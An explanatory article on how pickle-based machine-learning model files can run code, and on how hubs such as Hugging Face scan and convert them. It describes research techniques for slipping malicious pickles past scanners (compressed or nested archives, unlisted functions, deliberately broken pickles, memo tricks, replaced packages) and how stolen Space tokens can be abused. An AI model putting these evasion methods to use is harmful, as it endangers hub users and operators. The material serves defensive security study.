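# Isolated scanning and conversion of untrusted model files on model hubs

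## Why can opening a model file run code?

A model hub is a website where people share trained machine-learning models. Hubs accept files from strangers, and several common model formats can run code on the machine that opens them. To protect users, hubs and related services inspect uploaded files for dangerous contents (scanning) or rewrite them in a format that does not store code (conversion). Both can involve opening an unvetted file, so operators try to do them in an isolated environment called a sandbox.

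The company Hugging Face runs the best-known hub. In mid-2026 the company counted over two million models on it, along with 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million small applications. Each is stored in a repository, a folder whose changes the hub records with Git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code.

### What a model file holds

A neural network computes its output by combining the input with many numbers called weights, which are set during training. A saved model consists mostly of these numbers, stored in named tensors, which are arrays with a fixed shape and number type. *Serialization semantics* (2026), a page in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, shows the contents of one very small layer: three ones under the name "weight", three zeros under "bias", two more rows of three numbers that track averages, and a counter. PyTorch calls such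 a collection of named tensors a state dict. A large language model has the same kind of contents, with billions of numbers instead of thirteen.

The danger comes from the method of saving a model to disk, since a list of numbers does not itself require code. A running program keeps a model in memory as connected objects, but a file is a sequence of bytes, so the program has to convert the objects into bytes to save them. Programmers call this conversion serialization and the reverse step, rebuilding the objects from the file, deserialization.

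Python, the language of most machine-learning software, includes a serialization module named pickle, and the files it writes are also called pickles. The module's reference page, Python's *pickle*, compares it with JSON, a plain-text data format. By default, JSON covers only a few basic types, such as numbers, text and lists, while pickle covers an extremely large range of Python objects, including instances of classes the programmer defined, usually without extra work. The page warns against ever unpickling data from an untrusted source, because an attacker can construct a pickle that executes arbitrary code while it loads. Reading untrusted JSON does not in itself create that danger.

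### A pickle is a small program

A JSON file describes a value, whereas a pickle is a list of instructions for building one. It is, in the words of a comment in Python's source code, "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine is software inside Python with two storage areas. The stack is a pile of objects on which instructions add and remove items at the top, and the memo is a set of numbered slots for objects that a later instruction may need again. The machine executes each instruction, called an opcode, once and in order until it reaches one named STOP. The object then on top of the stack is the result.

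Python also ships a disassembler, which prints the instructions in a pickle without executing them. The example in Python's *pickletools* is a pickle of the pair (1, 2), for which the disassembler prints six instructions. Here they are with the effect of each:

| Byte position | Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO 3 | States the version of the pickle format | empty |
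| 2 | BININT1 1 | Pushes the integer 1 | 1 |
| 4 | BININT1 2 | Pushes the integer 2 | 1, 2 |
| 6 | TUPLE2 | Replaces the top two items with one pair | (1, 2) |
| 7 | BINPUT 0 | Copies the top item into memo slot 0 | (1, 2) |
| 9 | STOP | Ends the program and returns the top item | empty |

The whole pickle is ten bytes long. It refers to no function, and loading it builds a pair of numbers and does nothing else.

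Pickle has opcodes of this kind for numbers, text, lists and other built-in types. For other objects it has a more general method: the file contains the name of a function and the arguments to give it, and Python calls that function during loading. The test listings in Python's source include a harmless case. The oldest versions of the format had no opcode for a byte string (raw bytes, as distinct from text). To save the byte string "abc", Python therefore wrote instructions for making it out of text:

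1. GLOBAL looks up the function `encode` in the module `_codecs` and pushes the function itself onto the stack.
2. The next instructions push the text "abc" and the name of a character encoding, "latin1", and bundle the two into a tuple, Python's term for a fixed sequence of values.
3. REDUCE takes the function and the tuple off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and pushes whatever comes back. Here that is the byte string "abc".

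Newer pickles often contain STACK_GLOBAL instead of GLOBAL. It does the same job but takes the module and function names from the stack, where earlier instructions put them.

Programmers can control this step by defining a `__reduce__` method in a class. When a program saves an object of that class, pickle calls the method, which returns a function and a tuple of arguments, and writes both into the file. When another program loads the file, Python calls the function with those arguments. Another method, `__setstate__`, restores an object's contents after Python has created it. Python's manual illustrates its use with an object that reads a text file line by line. Pickle can't save an open file, so the object saves the file's name and the number of the line it had reached. On loading, `__setstate__` reopens the file and reads forward to that line. Loading this pickle therefore runs code and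 reads a file from disk, as the programmer intended.

Whoever writes a pickle file chooses which functions Python calls when loading it. By default, Python imports any function or class named in the file, without checking whether it has anything to do with rebuilding data. Pickle stores functions by name only, so a function's code must already exist on the machine that loads the file. In practice this restriction stops very little, because Python's built-in functions include some that execute text as code, and a pickle can carry any text. The pickle machine itself has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but the functions it calls can use all of Python. Importing a module can also run code before anything calls a function in it, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*.

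The code runs during loading, so inspecting the loaded object afterwards is too late to stop it. The object may also look normal. In a demonstration on the same page, Hugging Face added instructions to a pickle of one short sentence so that loading it ran extra code. The code printed a message, and Python then returned the original sentence intact. An attacker can do the same to a real model without changing its weights, so the user still gets a working model.

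Python's developers have long known that loading a pickle can run code. Up to version 2.2, Python called a function from a pickle only if someone had marked or registered it as safe. Version 2.3, released in 2003, dropped those checks and, as a comment in Python's source puts it, "any pretense that it might be safe" to load strangers' pickles. Nobody had done the security analysis needed to promise safety, and the developers saw no use that would justify the effort, though this was before public hubs were full of strangers' pickles. The manual now suggests signing a file where tampering is a concern. This only partly helps on a hub, because a signature can establish who produced a file but not whether that person is honest.

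### Inside a PyTorch file

PyTorch saves models with pickle by default. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) argue that PyTorch's adoption of pickle effectively made it the industry standard. They also traced the calls made by the public loading functions of machine-learning libraries, and found five libraries in which loading a model can lead to loading a pickle: the general-purpose Python libraries NumPy and Joblib, along with PyTorch, TensorFlow (with its companion Keras), and Nvidia's NeMo. Users of these libraries may therefore run a pickle without calling pickle themselves.

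A modern PyTorch file usually has a name ending in .pt or .pth, and it is a ZIP archive, the same kind of container that people use to bundle documents. PyTorch has written files this way, without compression, since version 1.6.0. The archive has these entries:

- `data.pkl` is a pickle of the saved object, minus the raw numbers.
- `data/0`, `data/1` and so on hold the raw numbers, with one entry for each block of memory that the tensors used.
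- `byteorder` records whether the saving machine put the smallest or the largest byte of a number first.
- `version` holds a version number for use at load time.

The pickle contains a marker, called a persistent ID in Python, in place of each block of numbers, and the loading program fetches the matching block. This saves space when tensors overlap. In PyTorch's example, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and a second holds only the even ones. The archive stores the nine numbers once, and the pickle describes how each tensor reads from them. As a side effect, saving a slice of five numbers from a tensor of 999 writes all 999 to the file.

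The split also confines the security problem to `data.pkl`, a comparatively tiny file that contains the instructions. The entries under `data/` are inert, though they can take up many gigabytes.

A tensor is not a built-in Python type, and pickle has no opcode for it. The `data.pkl` in an ordinary PyTorch file therefore has to call PyTorch's own functions to rebuild its tensors, using the same lookup and call instructions that an attacker would use. This means a function call alone is not a sign of an attack, so hubs' scanners look mainly at which functions are named. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's own loader has by default permitted only a fixed list of functions.

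### The safetensors layout

Conversion services aim to produce files in a format that contains no instructions. Hugging Face developed safetensors for this purpose. The research group EleutherAI, an early partner in the work, explains the motive in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*: PyTorch relied on pickle, anyone could upload to the hub, and Hugging Face could do no more about existing PyTorch files than flag the suspicious-looking ones.

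A safetensors file has three parts, in the order that Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies:

1. Eight bytes hold a single whole number, N, with its smallest byte first. N is the length of the header.
2. The next N bytes are the header, a piece of JSON text. For every tensor it lists a name, a type of number, a shape and two offsets.
3. The rest of the file is the byte buffer, which holds the raw numbers of all the tensors.

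The two offsets give the positions, measured from the start of the byte buffer, where a tensor's numbers begin and end. The second offset points just past the tensor's last byte, so subtracting the first from the second gives the tensor's size in bytes.

A small case makes this concrete. The sample code in Hugging Face's *Safetensors* saves a tensor named "attention" with two rows and three columns. Suppose that it is the only tensor in the file and that its entries are 32-bit floating-point numbers. It has 2 × 3 = 6 entries of 4 bytes each, which makes 24 bytes. Its offsets therefore run from 0 to 24, and the complete header is:

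```
{"attention":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

This header is 65 characters long, so the first eight bytes of the file hold the number 65. (The format allows extra spaces at the end of the header, which would raise that number.) The byte buffer starts after 8 + 65 = 73 bytes, and the whole file is 73 + 24 = 97 bytes long. If a 2 × 2 tensor of the same type came next in the buffer, it would take up 16 bytes and have the offsets 24 and 40.

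The arithmetic is the same for real models. A developer's post on Zenn, a Japanese blogging site, shows the start of the header of SmolLM-135M, a small language model. The first tensor has 49,152 rows and 576 columns of 32-bit numbers. Its offsets are 0 and 113,246,208, and the second equals 49,152 × 576 × 4. The entire header takes up 30,368 bytes.

To load such a file, a program reads N, parses the JSON and picks out the byte ranges it wants. It never looks up a function by a name in the file. If someone put a function's name in the header, the program would treat it only as text labelling a tensor.

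The loading software can also have bugs. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. The auditors found no critical flaw that led to arbitrary code execution. They found that missing checks allowed polyglot files, which are valid in more than one format at once, and the developers fixed this. EleutherAI concedes that no audit can prove the absence of flaws. Developers can fix a parser bug, but pickle's function calls are part of its design, and removing them would break ordinary model files.

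### Other formats that can carry code

Pickle is the most common case but not the only one. Keras, a library for building neural networks from ready-made layers, offers a Lambda layer. According to CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, this layer lets a developer save arbitrary Python code as part of a model. Keras's `safe_mode` setting is supposed to block such code at load time, but it has had flaws. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* reports that Keras did not check .h5 and .hdf5 files for unsafe code, whatever settings the user chose. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12481* describes a fault in Keras 3.14.0 that left `safe_mode` off in some calls where the programmer had not set it explicitly.

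TorchScript, another way of saving PyTorch models, stores a model's methods along with its weights. According to an older PyTorch design document, TorchScript archives contain a `code` folder of human-readable source files next to the pickles and raw numbers.

### Where the code runs

Code that starts during loading has the same privileges as the program that opened the file. On a researcher's laptop, it can access the researcher's documents and saved passwords. On a server that opens files for other people, the damage depends on what the operator has put there, which on Hugging Face is often Spaces and access tokens.

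A Space is a small web application that Hugging Face hosts, typically to demonstrate a model. Its code sits in a Git repository, and every change to that code rebuilds and restarts the application. Owners often need to give the application a password or key, which Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* advises them to enter as "secrets" in the Space's settings rather than put in the code. In many Spaces, the application receives these secrets as environment variables, named values that any code in the running program can read. A Space can also send requests to the internet over the standard web ports. If such a Space opens a malicious pickle, the attacker's code can read the secrets and send them out.

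The secret is often an access token, a string that a program presents instead of a password to act for an account. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* distinguishes tokens by role. A read token gives read access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones. A write token also allows changes to every repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner selects, and Hugging Face recommends it for production use because a leak then does less harm.

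Programs with tokens can also propose changes to other users' repositories by opening a pull request, which the repository's owner can accept or reject. On this hub, contributors push the proposal to a special branch inside the original repository, as Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains, whereas many code-hosting sites have them make a full copy of the repository first. Community members can also open a pull request directly from the website, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions*. The proposal appears under the name of the account that made it, so an owner who trusts that account may accept the change without checking it closely.

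A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. Containers are a lighter kind of sandbox that keeps programs apart but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. Small virtual machines are heavier because each starts its own operating system, which gives code trying to break out more to get through. Neither kind protects a secret placed inside it. If a service keeps a write token in the sandbox where it opens pickles, a malicious pickle's code can use that token without breaking out.

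## How do hubs scan uploaded files, and do they open them?

Hubs mostly scan uploaded files without loading them. In this approach, called static scanning, a program inspects the file's bytes and pickle instructions without executing them. Dynamic scanning loads the file in a sandbox and records what its code tries to do to the machine. Researchers have run dynamic scanners on tens of thousands of files from Hugging Face, but the checks Hugging Face publicly describes are static.

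### An upload's path through Hugging Face

Every commit to a Hugging Face repository starts a series of scans. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) lists three programs that make up the hub's own checks. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for malware in files of every type. PickleScan looks for dangerous function names in pickles. TruffleHog looks for passwords and keys left in the repository by mistake, so it mainly protects the uploader.

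Hugging Face shows the antivirus result as a badge beside the file, reading "ok" or "infected". According to its *Malware Scanning*, the scan can take a few minutes. If a file has neither badge, the scan may not have started, may still be running, or may have failed. If the scan marks even one file as unsafe, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears as safe again.

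Antivirus programs traditionally look for signatures, which are byte patterns found in known malware. A malicious pickle may contain no such pattern, since a few ordinary instructions and a line of text are enough for an attack. Hugging Face therefore warned in its pickle documentation that ClamAV did not cover pickle exploits. That warning is now out of date. In August 2025 Cisco, whose Talos group develops ClamAV, announced an update that detects deserialization risks in common model files, such as .pt and .pkl, within milliseconds. Cisco also took on scanning every public file on Hugging Face.

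### How PickleScan reads a pickle

Since a pickle refers to functions by name, PickleScan checks the names, in four steps:

1. The scanner finds the pickle, which in a modern PyTorch file is the `data.pkl` entry.
2. It lists the pickle's instructions with `genops`, a function of Python's own disassembler, so nothing in the file runs.
3. It collects the imports. The scanner can copy the names directly from a GLOBAL instruction. For STACK_GLOBAL it has to search the earlier instructions for them, because the stack is empty unless the pickle runs.
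4. It compares the names with lists of imports that Hugging Face considers safe or unsafe.

The hub then shows the imports beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes the colours in use at the time. The hub used red for names such as `exec` and `eval`, the built-in functions that execute text as code. It used yellow, orange or grey for imports that seemed less likely to be malicious, including the function that rebuilds a PyTorch tensor, so an ordinary PyTorch file could carry a mild warning colour.

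The hard part is deciding which names belong on the lists. A deny list flags only the functions it names, so it misses any dangerous function that nobody has added. With an allow list, everything unlisted is flagged, including unusual imports in harmless models. Hugging Face keeps lists of safe and unsafe imports on what it calls a best-effort basis. It does not actively audit Python packages and warns that the scan is not foolproof. Its documentation also proposes a stricter scheme, in which a model would come with a file of permitted imports and be marked as dangerous if it used any others.

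The security firm Trail of Bits took the stricter approach with Fickling, its tool for analysing pickles. Users who are sure a flagged file is safe can add its imports to the allow list (Trail of Bits, *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). They may have to do so quite often. In tests by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026), Fickling flagged a harmless model for using `transformers`, Hugging Face's popular model library.

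### What the outside scanners add

Hugging Face also displays results from other companies' scanners. Protect AI, a security company, joined in October 2024 with a scanner named Guardian. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company, Guardian scans files in public repositories, covers pickle, Keras and other formats, and draws on reports from bounty hunters. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by April 2025.

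Guardian's reports distinguish potentially dangerous code from code that is dangerous. One report from November 2024, which Palo Alto Networks now hosts, rates a Keras Lambda layer "Suspicious" if it can execute code at load time and "Unsafe" if the scanner detected arbitrary code execution in it. The report has a separate heading for threats that take effect after loading, when someone runs the model.

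The software company JFrog joined in March 2025 to reduce false alarms. Its scanner extracts any embedded code, decompiles it (turns it back into readable source) and analyses what it would do. JFrog (2025) gives the example of `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to obtain a dangerous function, but some object-detection models use it to fetch their own methods. A scanner that checks only the function's name flags both uses. JFrog reported that over 96% of the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" were false positives, though it had a commercial interest in this figure because it was selling a product to reduce them.

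JFrog also complained that existing tools marked any model with a Lambda layer as suspicious, regardless of the layer's code. This was not quite fair to Protect AI, whose report four months earlier already included the separate "Unsafe" verdict. But JFrog did find a model that was labeled only "suspicious" even though its Lambda layer ran a system command. The two companies' labels also mean different things. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face's "Dangerous" mark may appear on models with nothing malicious in them and may be missing from malicious ones.

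In October 2025 Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on files from many antivirus engines. Hugging Face (2025) compares file hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, so it shares no raw contents with VirusTotal. The check takes little compute and protects confidentiality, but it can only match files that VirusTotal already knows, and changing a single byte of a malicious model gives it a new hash.

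A hub's scan results aren't necessarily independent of each other. VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was adding support for PickleScan and for ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, so several results may come to depend on the same analysis. Scanners can also give conflicting results for the same file. Promptfoo, which makes a competing scanner, published the results for one 7.6-megabyte PyTorch file. ClamAV flagged it as suspicious, PickleScan listed its suspicious imports for information only, JFrog and Protect AI found no issue, and VirusTotal's result was still in the queue.

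### Reading a file and running it

Casey and colleagues found nine model files on Hugging Face whose code connected to an outside machine and gave it control of a command line. They looked up one of these files on the hub, where a static scanner had correctly flagged it for using `exec`. But `exec` runs whatever text it receives, and the flag did not show what that text would do. The team's own dynamic scanner loaded the files and recorded the calls that opened the connection.

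Static scanning is fast, doesn't need the libraries that the model depends on, and can check instructions that would never run on the scanner's machine. Digregorio and colleagues had to leave three malicious models out of a comparison because the models' code worked only on Windows and the experiments ran on Linux. A static scanner on Linux can still read the function names in such a file.

Static scanning can miss malicious behavior because much of what happens during loading depends on code outside the file. JFrog describes a model that existing scanners had marked as safe. Its pickle named a helper function in the `transformers` library that looked harmless but was used to download and load a second, malicious model. A static scanner can catch this only if it accounts for what the library function does with its arguments.

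A dynamic scanner doesn't need to know this in advance, because it records what the code does when it runs. To open a file, start another program or use the network, code has to send the operating system a request, known as a system call. An attacker can disguise the instructions in the file, but the code still has to make system calls to do any damage outside the program's own memory.

Casey and colleagues turned on Python's `settrace`, which reports function calls, just before loading a model and turned it off just afterwards. Many libraries contain compiled code that `settrace` can't trace, so the team also ran `strace`, a Linux tool that logs system calls. They then searched the logs for signs of network connections, new programs, changed file permissions, and the use of `exec` or `eval`.

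The tracer flagged 86 of the 12,973 models the researchers analysed. They inspected the 86 by hand and judged 14 to be malicious. The other 72 had opened a network socket connected only to the machine itself and closed it immediately, probably to test whether networking worked. A person may therefore still have to work out why a program made a particular system call.

The team ran the tracer in a Docker container to protect themselves from malicious files. In describing the tracer, they don't mention any limits on the container's network access. If the container could reach the internet and the attacker's server was still listening, loading a file like the nine above would have given the attacker a command line inside the container.

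An operator can block the connection and still detect the attack. The program makes its system call before the network refuses the connection, so the attempt still appears in the log. However, the scanner can't observe the next stage of the attack, such as a program that the code would have downloaded and run.

### A scanner that learns normal loading

Digregorio and colleagues built a more elaborate dynamic scanner, RE-MOAT. It reports any action that is not on a list of things ordinary models do, rather than searching for a few bad calls. Such a list is practical for models because those that use the same library go through much the same routine when loaded, while software in general varies too much. To learn that routine, the team ran 600 harmless models they had generated themselves and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand.

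The resulting lists are short, with between 4 and 21 entries each. The researchers made one for each pairing of a library with a phase, such as loading a model in PyTorch or making a prediction in Keras. The entries record the details of an action as well as its type. For example, reading the model file and reading the system's list of user accounts are both file reads, but loading a model requires only the first.

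A scan then proceeds as follows:

1. RE-MOAT imports the libraries and finishes their setup, so that it won't mistake their activity for the model's.
2. It sends a signal that starts the recording, loads the model, and sends another signal that stops it.
3. Between the signals, a debugger intercepts every system call as it begins, translates it into an action such as reading a particular file, and compares the action with the list.
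4. RE-MOAT logs any action that is not on the list, with details such as the file's path.

Casey and colleagues' tracer flagged a harmless model in a comparison dataset because a library imported during loading briefly tested the network. RE-MOAT's first step removes this source of false alarms by importing the library before recording starts.

The team ran RE-MOAT in a container on 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious, so there were no false alarms. Their behaviour ranged from running system commands to handing control to an outside machine. The team inspected only the flagged files, so we don't know how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed.

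The researchers also could not analyse 10,815 of the files, about 12%, because these needed libraries that were not installed. They had already left out files larger than 16 GiB for lack of computing power. A static scanner could have read the pickles in many of the excluded files without installing anything.

On a laptop, setup took about 0.1 to 2.3 seconds, and recording the system calls added at most a few seconds more. The larger burden for the operator is having enough memory for the model, keeping several versions of each library, and updating the lists when a library starts doing something new. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst needs one or two working days to add a new library. A hub would also have to do this for many models. Cisco reported in August 2025 that Hugging Face was gaining a new model every seven seconds on average, or more than 12,000 a day.

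Dynamic scanning only observes what happens during the scan. The scan of Hugging Face files only loaded the models, so it would have missed an attack that ran when a model made a prediction. RE-MOAT detected such attacks in separate tests because the researchers also ran the models. An attacker could also write code that checks for a debugger and does nothing if it finds one. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, although the researchers knew of no model on a hub that did it.

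The greatest drawback is the danger to the operator. Digregorio and colleagues turned off PyTorch's restricted loader and Keras's `safe_mode` so that more models would load and any attack could proceed. This makes sense for a scanner designed to observe attacks, but the attacker's code then runs, and the sandbox has to contain it. If the sandbox holds a token for downloading private models, the attacker can use it.

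### Why static scanners need isolation too

A static scanner doesn't execute the pickle, but it still has to process a file that an attacker may have designed to harm it. For example, an entry in a ZIP archive can have a name that includes a path to somewhere else on the disk, and a program that unpacks the archive without checking the names will write the file there. Protect AI reports that Guardian checks for this attack, known as archive slip, because it can harm a user who loads the model. It can also harm a scanner that unpacks the archive without the same check. A small archive can also expand to an enormous size and fill the scanner's disk or memory.

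Parsers, the parts of a program that interpret a file format, can also have bugs. In a language such as C, a parser bug may let a specially made file overwrite the program's memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to run code. The risk grows as scanners cover more formats, because each format needs code to interpret it. JFrog lists nine types of model file, including PyTorch, Keras and GGUF, a format people often use to run language models on their own computers. The decompiler is another complicated program that reads hostile input.

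GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, documents part of how Bailo, its software for managing models, scans files. GCHQ runs ClamAV from the official Docker image. It puts ModelScan behind a separate scanning service, which the rest of Bailo contacts through a web interface. Separating a scanner from the main application keeps a crash or takeover of one from immediately affecting the other, though this depends on what the scanning service can reach.

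Hugging Face publishes much less about its own isolation. Its pages on malware and pickle scanning cover what triggers the scans, what they look for and how the results appear. They omit where the scanners run, whether each file gets a fresh sandbox, whether the scanner can connect to the internet, and which credentials it holds. The announcements from Cisco, JFrog and VirusTotal leave out the same details. These omissions are not evidence that the isolation is poor, since a company may prefer not to publish details of its defences, but they leave outsiders unable to judge what an attacker would gain by exploiting a bug in one of the scanners.

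### Scanning at other hubs

Of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face has documented automatic scanning. They found none at PyTorch Hub, ModelScope or OpenCSG. At OpenMMLab, maintainers review each contribution by hand before accepting it, which is practical for its 16 repositories but would not be for two million. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Digregorio's team, also calls Hugging Face the only major hub that integrates scanners.

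Some more specialised sites also scan models. Civitai, a site best known for image-generation models, has an operation that runs ClamAV on a model file, according to the *ModelClamScan* page of its developer reference. The page covers how to request a scan and what response to expect, but not how Civitai isolates the scanner.

Arc en Ciel, a much smaller site, describes its process more fully in *Model Safety & Download Verification*. The site computes a hash for each local file and checks that the file's structure matches its format. Files that could contain a pickle also go through ClamAV and "restricted PyTorch checks", which include loading the file with limits on what it may do. So this hub does open some uploads, though with a guard that RE-MOAT deliberately removes. Arc en Ciel withholds these files from download for "isolated review" even if they load successfully. The page does not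 describe the isolation.

### Labelling or blocking

Hugging Face generally labels a suspicious file and lets the user decide whether to download it. Arc en Ciel blocks every file it has not marked as clean, including files still awaiting a scan and files whose scan failed. This closes a gap in the labelling approach, where a new file can be on the hub for several minutes before it has a badge. However, a fault in the scanner also delays legitimate uploads.

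Blocking is easier for Arc en Ciel because it has almost no files to block. By its own count in October 2026, all 16,064 entries available for download had passed, and none was in an older format that can contain a pickle. On Hugging Face, Casey and colleagues examined 22,834 model files from popular repositories in March 2024 and found that 59% were in formats they considered unsafe, including NumPy and ONNX as well as PyTorch's pickle-based format. A hub that suddenly refused to deliver such files would break a lot of working software.

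False alarms add to the harm of blocking. In March 2025, JFrog counted more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face with the "suspicious" label, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. If Hugging Face had blocked these models, users of the legitimate one would have lost access for no good reason. The label let them keep using it, but JFrog argues that people who see so many warnings learn to ignore them, even on malicious models.

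Many users never see the label on a model's web page because their programs download models by name. In 2024 Protect AI found that a program could load a flagged model, or a dataset in which ClamAV had found a virus, without receiving any warning. The security company Wiz reported the same year that Hugging Face's own platform would still run a flagged model.

Companies can block risky models themselves before they reach employees. JFrog sells a proxy, a server through which downloads pass, that refuses models JFrog considers high-risk. Cisco's Secure Access can also block potential threats in models from Hugging Face. Both let an organisation choose a stricter policy without imposing it on everyone else, but people who download directly from the hub still depend on noticing the label.

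## How much do scanners miss?

Scanners miss most of the malicious files that researchers build to get past them. Real attacks are rarer and often cruder, so scanners catch a larger share of them, but some have gone unnoticed. Scanners also raise many false alarms, which makes it hard to fix the problem by flagging more files.

### Hidden pickles and unlisted functions

A scanner can miss a malicious pickle by failing to find it inside the model file, or by finding it but not recognising the function it calls as dangerous. Liu and colleagues tested these two failures separately in 2025 on four scanners: the open-source PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's scanner, which also runs on Hugging Face.

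For the first test, the team looked for every route from a model file to a pickle in the five libraries it had identified as loading pickles, and found 22. Some are common, such as the ZIP archive that PyTorch normally writes. Others involve compression, an archive inside another archive, or an old format that a library can still read but no longer writes. The team then made malicious files for each route, all calling the same well-known dangerous function, so that a scanner would fail only if it didn't reach the pickle. There were 19 routes that all four scanners missed. Protect AI's scanner did best, detecting the other three, though at least one only in part.

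In the second test, every file was a plain pickle that all four scanners could read, and only the function varied. The team searched Python's standard library and three popular packages for functions that pass their arguments on to a dangerous call. A program first discarded those whose arguments could never reach one. A language model then wrote a trial attack for each remaining candidate, and the system tested it by running it. With some additions by hand, this produced 133 usable functions. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of them, and the other three missed all or nearly all.

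The 89% miss rate is high partly because the team was looking for functions missing from the scanners' deny lists, so it doesn't measure the share of malicious files that get through. But the result does show how hard it is to complete such a list, which has to name every dangerous function and every function that can call one. The list of imports that Hugging Face shows beside a file is little help, because many of the names sound harmless.

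In response, Protect AI upgraded its hosted scanner to cover some of the gaps and paid the team $6,000, with more than 40 reports still under review when the paper appeared. Keras closed one of the routes. The developers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on a server, replied that the reported route was an intended feature. Nvidia closed one route in NeMo but put off a decision on another for a year because it couldn't find a fix that left the software usable.

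More recent tests suggest the open-source scanners have been slow to improve. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested four of them on ten files based on Liu's loading tests, ranging from plain pickles to compressed ones. ModelScan caught two, PickleScan and Fickling caught three each, and a newer scanner called ModelAudit caught five. All four missed the same five compressed files.

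### When a scanner stops and a loader has already run

A scanner can also find the right pickle but stop partway through it. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but had no "unsafe" flag. Their pickles began with instructions that connected to an outside machine and gave it control of a command line. The pickle data was broken shortly after those instructions.

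To see why this matters, suppose a pickle has five instructions:

1. Look up a function.
2. Push its argument onto the stack.
3. Call the function.
4. A damaged instruction that makes no sense.
5. STOP.

Python executes each instruction as it reads it, so the function has already run by the time Python reaches the damaged fourth instruction and reports an error. PickleScan at the time checked that the whole pickle was valid before searching for dangerous functions, so the damaged instruction ended the scan before the search began. The user who loads such a file also gets an error message and may assume the download was bad.

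ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files. The first was a valid pickle that created a small text file when loaded, and the second was a copy with one damaged instruction near the end. PickleScan warned about the valid pickle but reported only an error for the damaged copy, which still created the text file when loaded.

The hub may have missed the two real models because of their compression rather than the damage. They used a different kind from PyTorch's usual one, which ReversingLabs thought was the likely cause. The compression also kept PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, so they posed little danger to someone who simply downloaded and loaded them. Karlo Zanki, the engineer who investigated the models, thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued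 by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. Hugging Face removed both within a day of the report and changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickles.

That change dealt with one case of a more general problem, in which a scanner stops with an error on a file that still loads. Liu's team searched for such cases in the code of PickleScan, ModelScan and the Python library both use to open ZIP files. They found nine, and seven got past all four scanners in their study. Six of the nine were in the ZIP library. PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, which accepts some malformed archives that Python's library rejects, so the scanner fails to open the file but the user's program loads it.

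Scanner developers can fix each of these bugs, but the scanner and the loader are still separate programs interpreting the same bytes, so any change to the loader can create a new mismatch. One remedy is to let the real loader unpack the file and to intercept the pickle just before Python executes it. A scanning service can also treat an error as a failed scan and hold the file back.

Hugging Face can label a file "Safe" even when none of its scanners can read it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports that the hub gave this label to two malicious files in the Skops format, which none of its scanners supported. The hub shows the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. If none of them can read a format, none returns a warning, and the file appears to have passed.

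### When a name doesn't say what will run

Some attacks leave a scanner with a readable pickle and no dangerous name to find. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found one that uses pickle's shorthand for function names. A file can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table outside the file. Earlier instructions in the same pickle can change that table, so a scanner has to track their effects to work out which function the number stands for.

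The team built two test files that exploited this. ModelScan scanned both without flagging either, and Fickling crashed on both. PickleScan flagged both, but only because they contained an import it didn't recognise, and it did not identify which function would run. The researchers notified the affected developers before publishing, but their paper mentions no response.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) moved the dangerous code out of the pickle and made 3,000 malicious models, 1,000 with each of three methods. In the first, the pickle calls a function from an obscure Python package. In the second, the function is in a separate file that comes with the model. In the third, the pickle calls a function that scanners trust, but a package from the attacker has replaced that function's code on the victim's machine.

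The team tested five tools on these models and on 3,000 popular harmless ones. One was PyTorch's restricted loader, and another was ModelTracer, the dynamic scanner that Casey's team had built. The table shows how many models each tool flagged or refused to load:

| Tool | Obscure package (of 1,000) | Separate file (of 1,000) | Replaced function (of 1,000) | Harmless models (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
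| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

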